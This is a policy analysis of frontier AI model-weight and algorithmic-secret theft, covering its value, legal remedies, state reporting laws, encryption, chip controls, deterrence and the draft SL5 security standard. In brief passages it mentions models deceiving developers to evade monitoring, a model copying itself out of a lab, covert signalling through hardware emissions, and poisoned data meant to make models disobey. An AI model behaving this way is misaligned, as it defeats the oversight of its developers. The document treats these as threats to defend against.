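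That thief would still have needed a model large enough for the technique to help. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thinks human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A thief with few chips might have to wait years to benefit from a technique like this, and the method might be public by then.

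Good methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests, using about a tenth of the computing power and money. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. A group that stole DeepSeek's methods would still need much of that hardware.

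### Converting computing power into time

Many secrets let a lab reach the same performance with less computing power. We can express such a saving as the time the whole field would normally take to achieve it. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every *H* months, a secret that cuts it by a factor of *F* is worth

*H* × log₂ *F* months.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a secret that cuts that compute by a factor of 2 equals eight months of average progress, and one that cuts it by a factor of 3 equals about 13 months.

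The eight-month figure, which RAND cites, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It is based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and is now out of date. In February 2026 Ho estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, or by half every 3.6 months, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold a year.

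| Rate of progress | Secret worth a factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 average: 2.8-fold a year | 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 2026, low end: 2-fold a year | 12 months | 19 months | 40 months |
| 2026, best guess: 10-fold a year | 3.6 months | 5.7 months | 12 months |
| 2026, high end: 50-fold a year | 2.1 months | 3.4 months | 7 months |

On the best current guess, a secret that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 3 is worth a little under six months of progress. That is less than half the older figure, because faster progress makes any single saving worth less time. A thief who takes several secrets can still gain a lot. Five methods that each cut the computing power needed by a third would together cut it by a factor of 7.6, worth about 11 months at the tenfold rate, provided their benefits don't overlap.

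Other researchers get very different rates, partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model's capability falls. It estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, which would make a factor of 3 equal to only three to five months of progress. At the other extreme, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that efficiency took about 13 months to double for models trained with a small, fixed amount of computing power. At that rate, a factor of 3 is equal to about 21 months of progress.

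The same secret can also be worth more to a thief with more chips. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power for the same result. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, those savings equal about 10 and 17 months of progress. These experiments were tiny compared with a modern lab's training runs, so the exact numbers won't apply at that scale.

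Nearly all the gains in that study came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the later scaling result about model size. Most individual secrets are therefore probably worth far less than a factor of 2, and a few are worth much more. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the measured progress. A thief who takes only the algorithms would miss that part of the progress.

The conversion gives the size of the jump, not how long the advantage lasts. A thief who jumps six months ahead keeps that advantage over other rivals until they find the same method, but gains no lead over the victim, who also has the method.

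### Abilities that stay dangerous

As Nevo pointed out, a model that can help someone cause mass harm stays dangerous after a better one comes out. UK AISI warns that publishing the weights of such a model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and the same is true if a thief publishes them.

UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar abilities. A theft shortens that time. If open models would normally take four to seven months to match a closed model's hacking ability, a thief who steals that model on its release day can start attacking that much earlier, without the lab's safeguards.

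After that, the stolen copy is still as dangerous, but it adds little to the overall danger because other attackers can download a similar model. Free models are already fairly capable. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network with no active defenders, and it completed the whole attack once. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

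Defences can make a stolen model less useful for hacking. Newer models can find the flaws it would exploit, and software makers can fix them, although this protects only people who install the fixes. Defences against a biological weapon would probably take longer to build. If developers also kept the dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish, a stolen model might have no free equivalent for years, and Nevo's fear would still be justified long after the lab had replaced the model.

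### A short theft with a lasting gain

The other exception is a model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is using an unreleased model, GPT-8, that makes its researchers five times as productive, and that a country that is behind steals it. In three months the thief's researchers would do 15 months' worth of work, a gain of 12 months. Even if a better model then came out and made the stolen one obsolete, the thief would keep its researchers' discoveries.

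The gain is smaller if the thief already has a good research assistant. If the stolen model multiplies research speed by *m*, the best free one multiplies it by *a*, and the thief's advantage lasts *T* months, the theft is worth

(*m* − *a*) × *T* months of ordinary research.

If a free model triples research speed, the thief gains 6 months from the three-month theft instead of 12. If the stolen model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 and the free one by a factor of 1.3, the thief gains less than three weeks.

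Banerjee's factor of five is an illustration, and there is little public evidence on the real figure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of a speed-up at OpenAI. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. That measures programming output, but research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for chips to run them.

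Chips could hold the thief back more here than anywhere else, because the thief needs them both to run the stolen model and to test its ideas. Ho argues that large efficiency gains may be hard to find without also increasing the computing power used for training. The victim can run the same model and probably has more chips, so the thief is more likely to partly catch up than to overtake.

The formula's estimate could also be too low, because faster research might produce better AI researchers, which would speed up research again. Ho thinks such a runaway loop is less likely than it first appeared but can't rule it out. If one began, a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one, and the most damaging theft would be of an unreleased model.

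## What can be done once a theft is known?

A lab that learns of a theft can't get the stolen weights or secrets back, but it may be able to make them harder to use, less harmful or obsolete sooner. Its options depend mostly on who the thief is. A court can order an American startup to stop using a stolen model, but a foreign intelligence agency can ignore such an order. Several of the best measures work only if the lab or its government set them up before the theft.

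### Taking the thief to court

An American lab can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and it needs evidence quickly. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to review their logs before a suspected employee learns of the investigation. Another company may hold the best evidence, for example if the employee entered secrets into a personal chatbot account. The lab can demand that the chatbot provider keep those records and, if necessary, ask a court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that applies until a fuller hearing.

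The court can then issue an injunction forbidding the defendant to use or share what they took, and later award damages. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the Act allows extra damages of up to twice the actual loss, so a thief could owe $300 million for a proven loss of $100 million. The loss is hard to prove when a model has not yet earned any money. Quinn Emanuel warn that a company can forfeit the extra damages if its employment agreements omit a required notice about whistleblowers.

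A court might also order the defendant to delete a model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission has required this in privacy cases, and the New York Times has asked for it in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Disgorgement would suit stolen weights well, because every version built on the stolen file depends on the theft. Machine unlearning is a milder remedy that reduces the influence of particular training data on a model. However, traces of the data often remain.

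Unlearning and deletion both work poorly as remedies for a stolen training method. There is no set of examples for the rival's model to unlearn, and the rival's engineers would still know the method after deleting the model. Even if the rival stole weights instead, the lab would have to trust that it had not kept a hidden copy.

Prosecutors can punish the person who took the secrets, though the punishment may be light. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, received a sentence of just under a year.

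The law is weakest against foreign states. A US court can't enforce an order against an intelligence agency on that agency's own territory. It has more power over a foreign company with American customers, assets or staff, because the company has something to lose. Charging foreign spies with crimes may make travel risky for them, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. The government may also prefer not to bring a case that would reveal how it learned of the theft, as it did with the atomic spy Theodore Hall.

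### What a lab must report

California and New York both require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but weight theft counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in a database of AI policy documents, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both use this definition.

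| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| When weight theft counts | When it results in death or bodily injury | When it results in death or bodily injury |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or has good reason to believe it happened |
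| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

So if a lab discovers that a foreign state has copied its best model, and nobody has been hurt so far, it doesn't have to report the theft under this part of either law. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, and on a plain reading a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been injured. Neither definition mentions algorithmic secrets.

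One exception is that a developer must report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. This could cover a model that copied itself out of the developer's systems. A theft could also become reportable if it led to a catastrophe under either law, such as a cyberattack that the stolen model carried out without meaningful human oversight and that caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

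New York can also fine a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue for breaking its own published safety framework. A lab that promised in its framework to report every theft would therefore have a reason to do so.

An earlier version of New York's law went further, covering the compromise or release of weights if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*). The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, who introduced them the next month (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

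These laws require too little after a theft. By the time someone is injured, the best chance to limit the harm may have passed. A lab should tell the federal government about a serious theft even if no state deadline applies.

### Weights that are useless without a key

Encryption can make a stolen file worthless by scrambling the weights with a secret number, called a key. Nobody can run the model without first unscrambling the weights. A modern key can have 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A thief trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one.

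A lab can come closest to undoing a theft when the thief took only the encrypted file. The lab can then encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. The stolen file stays useless even if the thief breaks in again, assuming the thief never got the old key and nobody breaks the encryption.

A chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by keeping them in an isolated part of the chip. The chip first sends the lab an attestation, which is a signed statement of the code it is running. If that code is on the approved list, the lab's key server releases the key. The chip decrypts the weights inside the isolated area, where even the data centre's administrators should not be able to read them.

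Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies already sell hardware with such features, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts. But even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Most current projects also cover only running models, not training them, though training produces a series of saved versions that are worth stealing too.

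Once a thief has a readable copy of the weights, cancelling the encryption key doesn't help. The file is a list of numbers that runs on any suitable chip without a key, so cancelling the key would lock only the lab's own copies.

A proposed device, the secure weight module, would make it much harder to get a readable copy of the weights. The weights would stay inside a sealed box that also did all the calculations, so only prompts could go in and only answers could come out. The chip would have no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights, and it would erase its secrets if someone tried to open the box. Gekker and colleagues suggest the module should slow the model down by less than 10%.

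The module is probably several years from production. Companies working on tamper resistance against the most capable states estimate that the tamper resistance alone will take 18 months to four years. Even a perfect module wouldn't stop distillation, because the model's answers still have to leave the module, and it couldn't protect a method that an engineer remembers.

### Denying the thief chips

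A government can try to keep a thief from getting enough chips to make full use of a stolen model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium and argues that governments should know where each one is. Sellers would need a licence for each export, officials would track the chips, and software built into the chips would report their location.

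Keeping chips from a thief is harder after the theft, because the thief may already have them. Export controls can still make a real difference if the thief wants to run many copies of the model. One copy of a two-terabyte model fits on 25 H100 chips, but 10,000 copies would need 250,000.

Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They argue that computing power largely determines how capable an AI system is, citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for a model and its test scores. But much of that power goes into training, which a thief with finished weights can skip. Chip controls are therefore much weaker against a terrorist group with a stolen model than against one trying to train its own.

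Controls on chips should work better against the theft of a training method. The thief can't benefit from the method without training a model, which at the frontier takes thousands of chips. But a method that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 3 would also cut the number of chips needed, so the theft itself weakens the controls.

### Letting defenders use the model first

Because the lab has the same model as the thief, it can find out what the stolen copy can do and warn the people at risk. If the main danger is hacking, the lab can give software makers early access to the model so that they can find and fix the flaws the thief would otherwise exploit.

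A simple calculation shows the limits of this approach. If defenders find a share *f* of the flaws that the thief could use, and a share *u* of users install the fixes in time, the remaining exposure is

1 − *fu*.

If defenders find 80% of the flaws and 75% of users install the fixes, 40% of the original exposure remains. Finding every flaw would reduce this only to 25%, because a quarter of users would still be running the old software. Getting people to install fixes may therefore matter more than finding the last few flaws. The formula gives every flaw and every user equal weight, but defenders would start with power stations and hospitals.

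Gekker and colleagues treat automated code review as a major opportunity for defenders. They also rank research into making AI write more secure code fifth in importance among the field's priorities. They don't test how quickly defenders could fix software after a theft, so it is unclear whether the lab could stay ahead of a thief who already has the model. Each company that gets early access also gives spies another way to learn about unfixed flaws.

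Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect the public from a new virus. The lab can still warn health officials and the companies that make DNA to order, some of which screen orders for known pathogens. It should warn them privately, because a public warning would also alert the thief that the model is good at helping with weapons.

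### Moving on to a better-protected model

For a lab worried mainly about competition, the simplest response is to build a better model, provided the lab can keep the thief from stealing that one too.

Suppose each new model has a 30% chance of being stolen. The chance that the lab keeps its next three models safe is 0.7³, or 34%. If better security cuts the risk for each model to 5%, that chance rises to 86%. A lab that rushes out a successor on the same insecure systems might just give the thief a better model. These figures also assume that the thefts are independent. If the same intruder is still inside, losing one model makes losing the next more likely.

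The successor can also make things worse if the lab trains it to be better at the dangerous task. Defenders would have a stronger model, but a second theft would do more damage than the first.

If the thief took a training method, the lab needs new methods as well as a better model. It could also publish the stolen method so that the thief has no advantage over other companies. But this would help every competitor and end the lab's legal protection for the secret, so publishing makes sense only if the lab worries more about the thief than about everyone else.

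### Deterrence

A government that punishes a theft can't undo it, but might discourage the next one. A thief who cares only about gain should be put off if

*p* × *C* > *V*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *C* is the cost of the punishment to the thief, and *V* is the value of the stolen model. Suppose a state values the model at $100 million, the lab has a 20% chance of noticing the theft, and the government punishes the right country in half of the cases that come to light. Then *p* is 10%, and the punishment has to cost the state more than $1 billion. If the lab doubled its chance of noticing, half that would be enough. States also care about prestige and military power, which are hard to put in dollars.

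Experts consulted for an AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority. The United States has not said how it would respond if a country stole a leading model, so a rival might reasonably expect to go unpunished. The agenda proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter public statement for rivals. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

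The public statement would have to be clear enough for rivals to believe it but vague enough to leave the government a choice about how to respond. Officials can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder, so the plan would need to cover cases in which the accused country denies responsibility. Rivals could also learn from the statement which model is worth stealing.

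Although the ranking is good evidence that specialists see a gap, it does little to show that a deterrence strategy would work. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, and they did not rank deterrence among the ten most cost-effective. No government office is responsible for writing such a strategy.

### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more drastic kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate others with superintelligent AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

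The sample escalation ladder for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with spying on developers. Next comes covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often, then open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally physical attacks and wider conflict. The ladder lists the theft of model weights under covert sabotage. MAIM is therefore mostly about stopping a dangerous project, not a plan for punishing thieves, and it includes theft among the ways a rival might respond to such a project.

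A victim could still apply the idea by threatening to sabotage a thief's data centres. The threat might work if the thief used the stolen model for AI research on thousands of chips in a known location. It would do little against a spy agency running one copy on a few dozen chips, and destroying the chips would not destroy a backup of the model weights.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a threat of sabotage would be credible. A nuclear launch is easy to see and plainly crosses a line, but AI progress is gradual and harder to observe, so countries may not agree on when to act. A rival could rebuild a damaged data centre or move training elsewhere. The attack could also start a war, since US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly points out that the plan assumes outsiders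 can recognise dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because its purpose is to disrupt a project before it becomes dangerous. They suggest one fairly clear red line, a fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human help, and expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that some ambiguity can help, since rivals won't want to find out exactly where the line is.

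The reply is more convincing for a huge AI project than for a theft, because punishing a thief requires knowing who the thief is. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, as reported by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a country loses about as much by giving up its project under threat as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push the country towards safer methods and make it spend money on defences.

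Good security also has a drawback, because it can alarm rival countries. Wildeford and Delaney note that stealing American models could let China keep up even if its own industry fell behind. A comment on their essay adds that theft resembles sabotage because it narrows the gap between countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, like Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This doesn't seem a good reason to leave weights unguarded, since criminals could take them too. But a government that helps its labs become much more secure should expect rivals to be alarmed, and should talk to them about it.

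### A year after the weights are stolen

Suppose that in March 2027 an intelligence agency warns a lab that a foreign state has a readable copy of the lab's best model. The lab had planned to release the model two months later.

On the first day, the lab saves its logs, closes the route the intruder used to take the model file, and replaces any passwords and keys the intruder might have used. The new keys protect the lab's other models but don't affect the stolen copy. The lab compares the stolen file with its own saved versions to confirm which model was taken, then tells the government what that model can do. If nobody has been hurt, the California and New York reporting deadlines don't apply.

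A lab should decide before any theft who has the authority to interrupt its work. Gekker and colleagues found that existing plans for responding to cyberattacks largely ignore model theft. They recommend that labs rehearse a plan for it, and rank such plans third for cost-effectiveness.

During the first month, the lab shares signs of the intrusion with other companies. Such sharing helped after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russian intelligence got into more than 200 organisations through updates to a widely used program. They had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that once investigators knew what the attack looked like, they began to find it everywhere. The lab also gives software makers access to the model and asks them to fix the most dangerous flaws. Its government considers sanctions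 and looks for large chip purchases by the thief.

The lab also has to decide whether to release the model on schedule. A delay would leave the thief as one of the few users, while a release would help defenders but also let criminals try to get around the model's safeguards. Giving defenders access a few weeks before everyone else seems a reasonable compromise.

By the end of the first year, the theft will probably have lost most of its commercial importance. If free models take three to eight months to catch up after a release, they will match the stolen model five to ten months after the theft. The lab should have a better model by then, ideally on more secure systems. There will still be unfixed software, the risk of biological weapons, and any discoveries the thief made with the model while it was ahead.

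### A year after a secret is stolen

Now suppose the lab finds that an engineer who has just left for a rival copied a document describing a training method that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 3.

On the first day, the lab preserves the engineer's devices and logs before contacting anyone outside. Its lawyers prepare a request for a restraining order, and its security team checks what else the engineer opened. The lab also works out who else knows the method, in case the engineer wasn't acting alone. The two state laws don't require the lab to report the theft.

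The response in the first month depends on who the rival is. If it is an American company, a court can order the engineer to return the files and stay off related work, and can order the company to preserve its code history. If it is a foreign state laboratory, the lab that was robbed can tell the FBI and its government can tighten chip controls, but neither can make the rival's engineers forget the method, so the lab should plan as if they are using it.

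The method is worth a little under six months of algorithmic progress, by the best current estimate of how fast the field advances. By the end of the first year, the field will have advanced about twice that far. The rival can still benefit from the method by combining it with newer techniques, unless one of them replaces it. The rival may also have trained a model with it. An American court could order that model deleted if the lab can prove the theft, but against a foreign state the lab's best remaining option is to find new methods and tell fewer people about them.

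| Response | Asset | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction, damages or deletion order | Both, though deletion suits weights better | A court has power over the user, and the lab can prove the theft |
| Prosecution | Both | Police can arrest the thief, and prosecutors can prove intent |
| Destroying the old key | Weights | The thief has only an encrypted copy and never got the key |
| Confidential computing or a secure weight module | Mostly weights | The lab installed it before the theft, and no readable copy got out |
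| Denying chips | Both, but more useful for training methods | The thief needs many more chips than it has and can't smuggle or rent them |
| Giving defenders the model first | Weights | The weakness can be fixed, and people install the fix before an attack |
| Moving to a successor | Weights, or secrets if the lab finds new methods | The thief can't steal the successor or the new methods |
| Deterrence by punishment | Both, but only for future thefts | The government can identify the thief and make the expected cost exceed the gain |
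| Threat of sabotage | Both, if the thief uses them in a large project | The project is visible and vulnerable, and the threat doesn't start a wider conflict |

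## What does a secure posture require, and how long does it take to build?

Replacing a stolen model helps only if the thief can't steal the replacement too. To protect it from a leading state's best spies, a lab would need to reach SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close. The slowest parts, such as new chips and shielded buildings, take years. A lab that already had those might finish the rest in about six months.

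### Where the leading labs stand

Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, once estimated that the leading labs were at around SL2 and moving towards SL3. The security reviews that the Financial Times described in December 2026 suggest they have since moved up. Most secondhand accounts say that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The reported ratings cover only those two companies, not Google DeepMind.

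According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outsider could easily misjudge whether a lab is slightly above or below level 3. But Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 supports the main point. As Faisal relays it, Anthropic said its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no other leading developer met that standard either. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this is better evidence than the reviews.

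Smaller gaps remain too. Offline monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on sensitive computing clusters, according to a blog post about the August report written from a security specialist's point of view (ai.rud.is, 2026).

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Such a model would be a far more tempting target, and it might arrive before the improvements do. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's scaling policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, mentions SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. That is a level above where the reviews put Anthropic itself.

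### An isolated network with the weights at its centre

The most detailed public plan for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. This first draft covers only measures a lab has to plan years ahead. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic helped with the draft, though neither necessarily endorses all of it.

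Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. By then, they argue, the lab will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because their first step is to cut the lab's most sensitive work off from the internet.

Training, research and internal use of the protected models would take place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. It could link several sites, including an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites would pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic.

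Customers couldn't reach a model on this network. The lab could sell access to a less sensitive model hosted elsewhere, but that works only if the two models have different weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but has broader filters. A thief who copied the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model. To protect a model like Mythos 5 at level 5, Anthropic would have to stop selling the public version or train a separate model for the public.

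Inside the isolated network, the weights would be kept in weight enclaves, smaller networks with stricter rules. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't type in commands and experiment with code there, as they normally do. To try something new, they have to work in the wider isolated network or get the code approved first. The draft also puts AI-run experiments in the wider network, in confined environments with few privileges.

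This arrangement is less restrictive than it sounds, because using a model doesn't require access to the file containing its weights. Nevo pointed out in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that most staff don't need to read the weights. A programmer who asks the model for help needs only its answers. Someone running a training job needs the job to change the weights, but doesn't need to be able to copy them to a laptop. The arrangement most restricts people who study the weights themselves, such as interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model. Thiergart and colleagues would have these researchers run their tools inside the enclave, where the ban on unapproved code would slow them down considerably.

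### The limit on outgoing data

A physical device at the edge of each enclave would cap how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this outbound bandwidth limit as the last line of defence, because it still works when every alarm has failed. They don't specify a limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants a theft to take.

To make stealing a two-terabyte model take at least two years, a lab would need to limit data leaving the enclave to about 0.25 megabits per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. That limit would allow roughly 600 million tokens of plain text a day, which would be plenty for a few thousand human researchers but not enough for 10,000 AI agents that each sent out 100,000 tokens a day.

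Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The lab could send out only the model's answers, without its lengthy reasoning, or add up the results of an experiment inside the enclave and export the totals. It could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, though each system adds software that an intruder might exploit.

The limit works only if the model is much larger than all the data that has to leave. A thief may compress the weights first, so a lab should base its limit on the smallest useful version of the model rather than the original file.

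The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several data centres. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Chips normally exchange huge amounts of data constantly during training, so Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across sites may become infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is for each site to train separately and exchange updates on disks once a day.

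### Buildings that leak no signals

The isolated network would operate only in buildings that follow ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material inside is stored.

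Computers also give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with what they calculate, so a well-equipped spy can learn something about the data from outside. Thiergart and colleagues say an advanced AI model might also deliberately vary these emissions to communicate in secret. Shielding and filtered power supplies counter both risks. The racks that hold the weights would have their own shielding, which is required to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, though Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need that much.

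### Chips that keep their own server out

An AI chip, or accelerator, normally sits in a server that controls it. An intruder who takes over the server may be able to read the weights from the chip's memory. The draft therefore requires a strict form of confidential computing, in which the chip blocks the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything and encrypts the results before restoring that access. The chip also encrypts whatever it sends to other chips, runs only signed code, and may erase its secrets if someone tampers with it.

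No commercial chip met all of these requirements when the draft appeared in March 2026. For instance, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues also say that chip makers' commercial security models exclude physical attacks, such as someone opening the chip.

Even with signed code, an intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks data. The draft lists two proposed solutions as promising. The chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or operations could be merged into larger blocks that the lab has checked as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either would work for everyday training and research.

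### Staff and suppliers

The lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff would fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The lab would repeat background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the upper levels would also have interviews and give notice of travel, and those at the top level would accept restrictions on later jobs.

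Sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them at the highest level. This rule helps a great deal if the group is small. At the 0.5% rate Dean assumed, a group of 20 custodians has a 10% chance of including at least one leaker but only about a 0.4% chance of including two or more. With 100 custodians, the chance of two or more is 9%. The real risk could be higher, because a spy agency that knew the rule would try to recruit a second custodian.

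A private company can't search government files on a job applicant. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), labs are hiring people from US intelligence agencies, and OpenAI is reportedly recruiting from the CIA. Those recruits know how spies work, but hiring them doesn't give a lab a government's legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting may require government contracts, shared intelligence or even new laws.

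The lab also needs to check its suppliers, because someone who can alter a chip in the factory can defeat every defence that depends on that chip. It would keep lists of approved manufacturers, test samples of new chips and examine critical parts with X-rays or electrical tests. It would also have to make its suppliers hold their own suppliers to the same rules.

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another kind of supply. Web pages, code and training data can contain text designed to corrupt a model or make it disobey. A lab would hold all outside data in a separate area until automated screening had cleared it, with people reviewing suspicious cases. But they say the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a lab could follow this part of the draft perfectly and still let in poisoned data.

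### What has to start early

Long-lead items are measures that a lab must begin years before it needs them. Chips are the clearest example, because designers have to include security features before the final design goes to the factory. A lab that asks for these features afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips.

| Measure | Why it has to start early | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
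| Shielded buildings | The lab has to find a site, build to strict rules and inspect the result | Whether a lab can credibly certify its own buildings |
| Secure accelerators | Features have to be in the chip's design before production | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
| Staff vetting | The lab needs trained investigators and perhaps new legal powers | Whether private vetting is enough, and how to treat foreign staff |
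| Enclaves and outbound limits | Researchers have to change how they train and test models | How low to set the limit, and whether training across sites can continue |
| Links between sites | The design of the whole network depends on them | Whether any long-distance link is safe from a leading state |
| Screening outside data | It depends on research that hasn't succeeded yet | Whether reliable screening is possible |

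In the draft, the lab's own security chief certifies its buildings, while US intelligence agencies have an official certify theirs. The choice of certifier matters because a security chief who reports to a chief executive in a hurry may find it hard to reject a finished building.

Privacy law could also limit how far a lab may monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure how much monitoring is legal in California, where many labs are based, or in Illinois. The draft doesn't yet include defences specifically against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, though many of the measures against spies would help.

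### What the protection of secrets adds

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the measures a lab has to add to protect its algorithmic secrets, assuming it has already protected its weights to a suitable level. The measures at their first two insight levels are mostly good practice that many labs may already follow, but those from ISL3 upwards change how people work.

| | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
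| Dividing information | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Encryption separates compartments | Nobody works in two of the top compartments |
| Devices and networks | No personal devices or removable drives for research | Isolated networks; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Secrets stay within approved networks and rooms |
| Staff | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Staff report relationships; strict rules on foreign travel | Government-style clearance and travel restrictions |
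| Place of work | Clear desks, and windows that outsiders can't see through | Soundproof, shielded rooms; remote work only from approved places | No remote work, and possibly living quarters on site |

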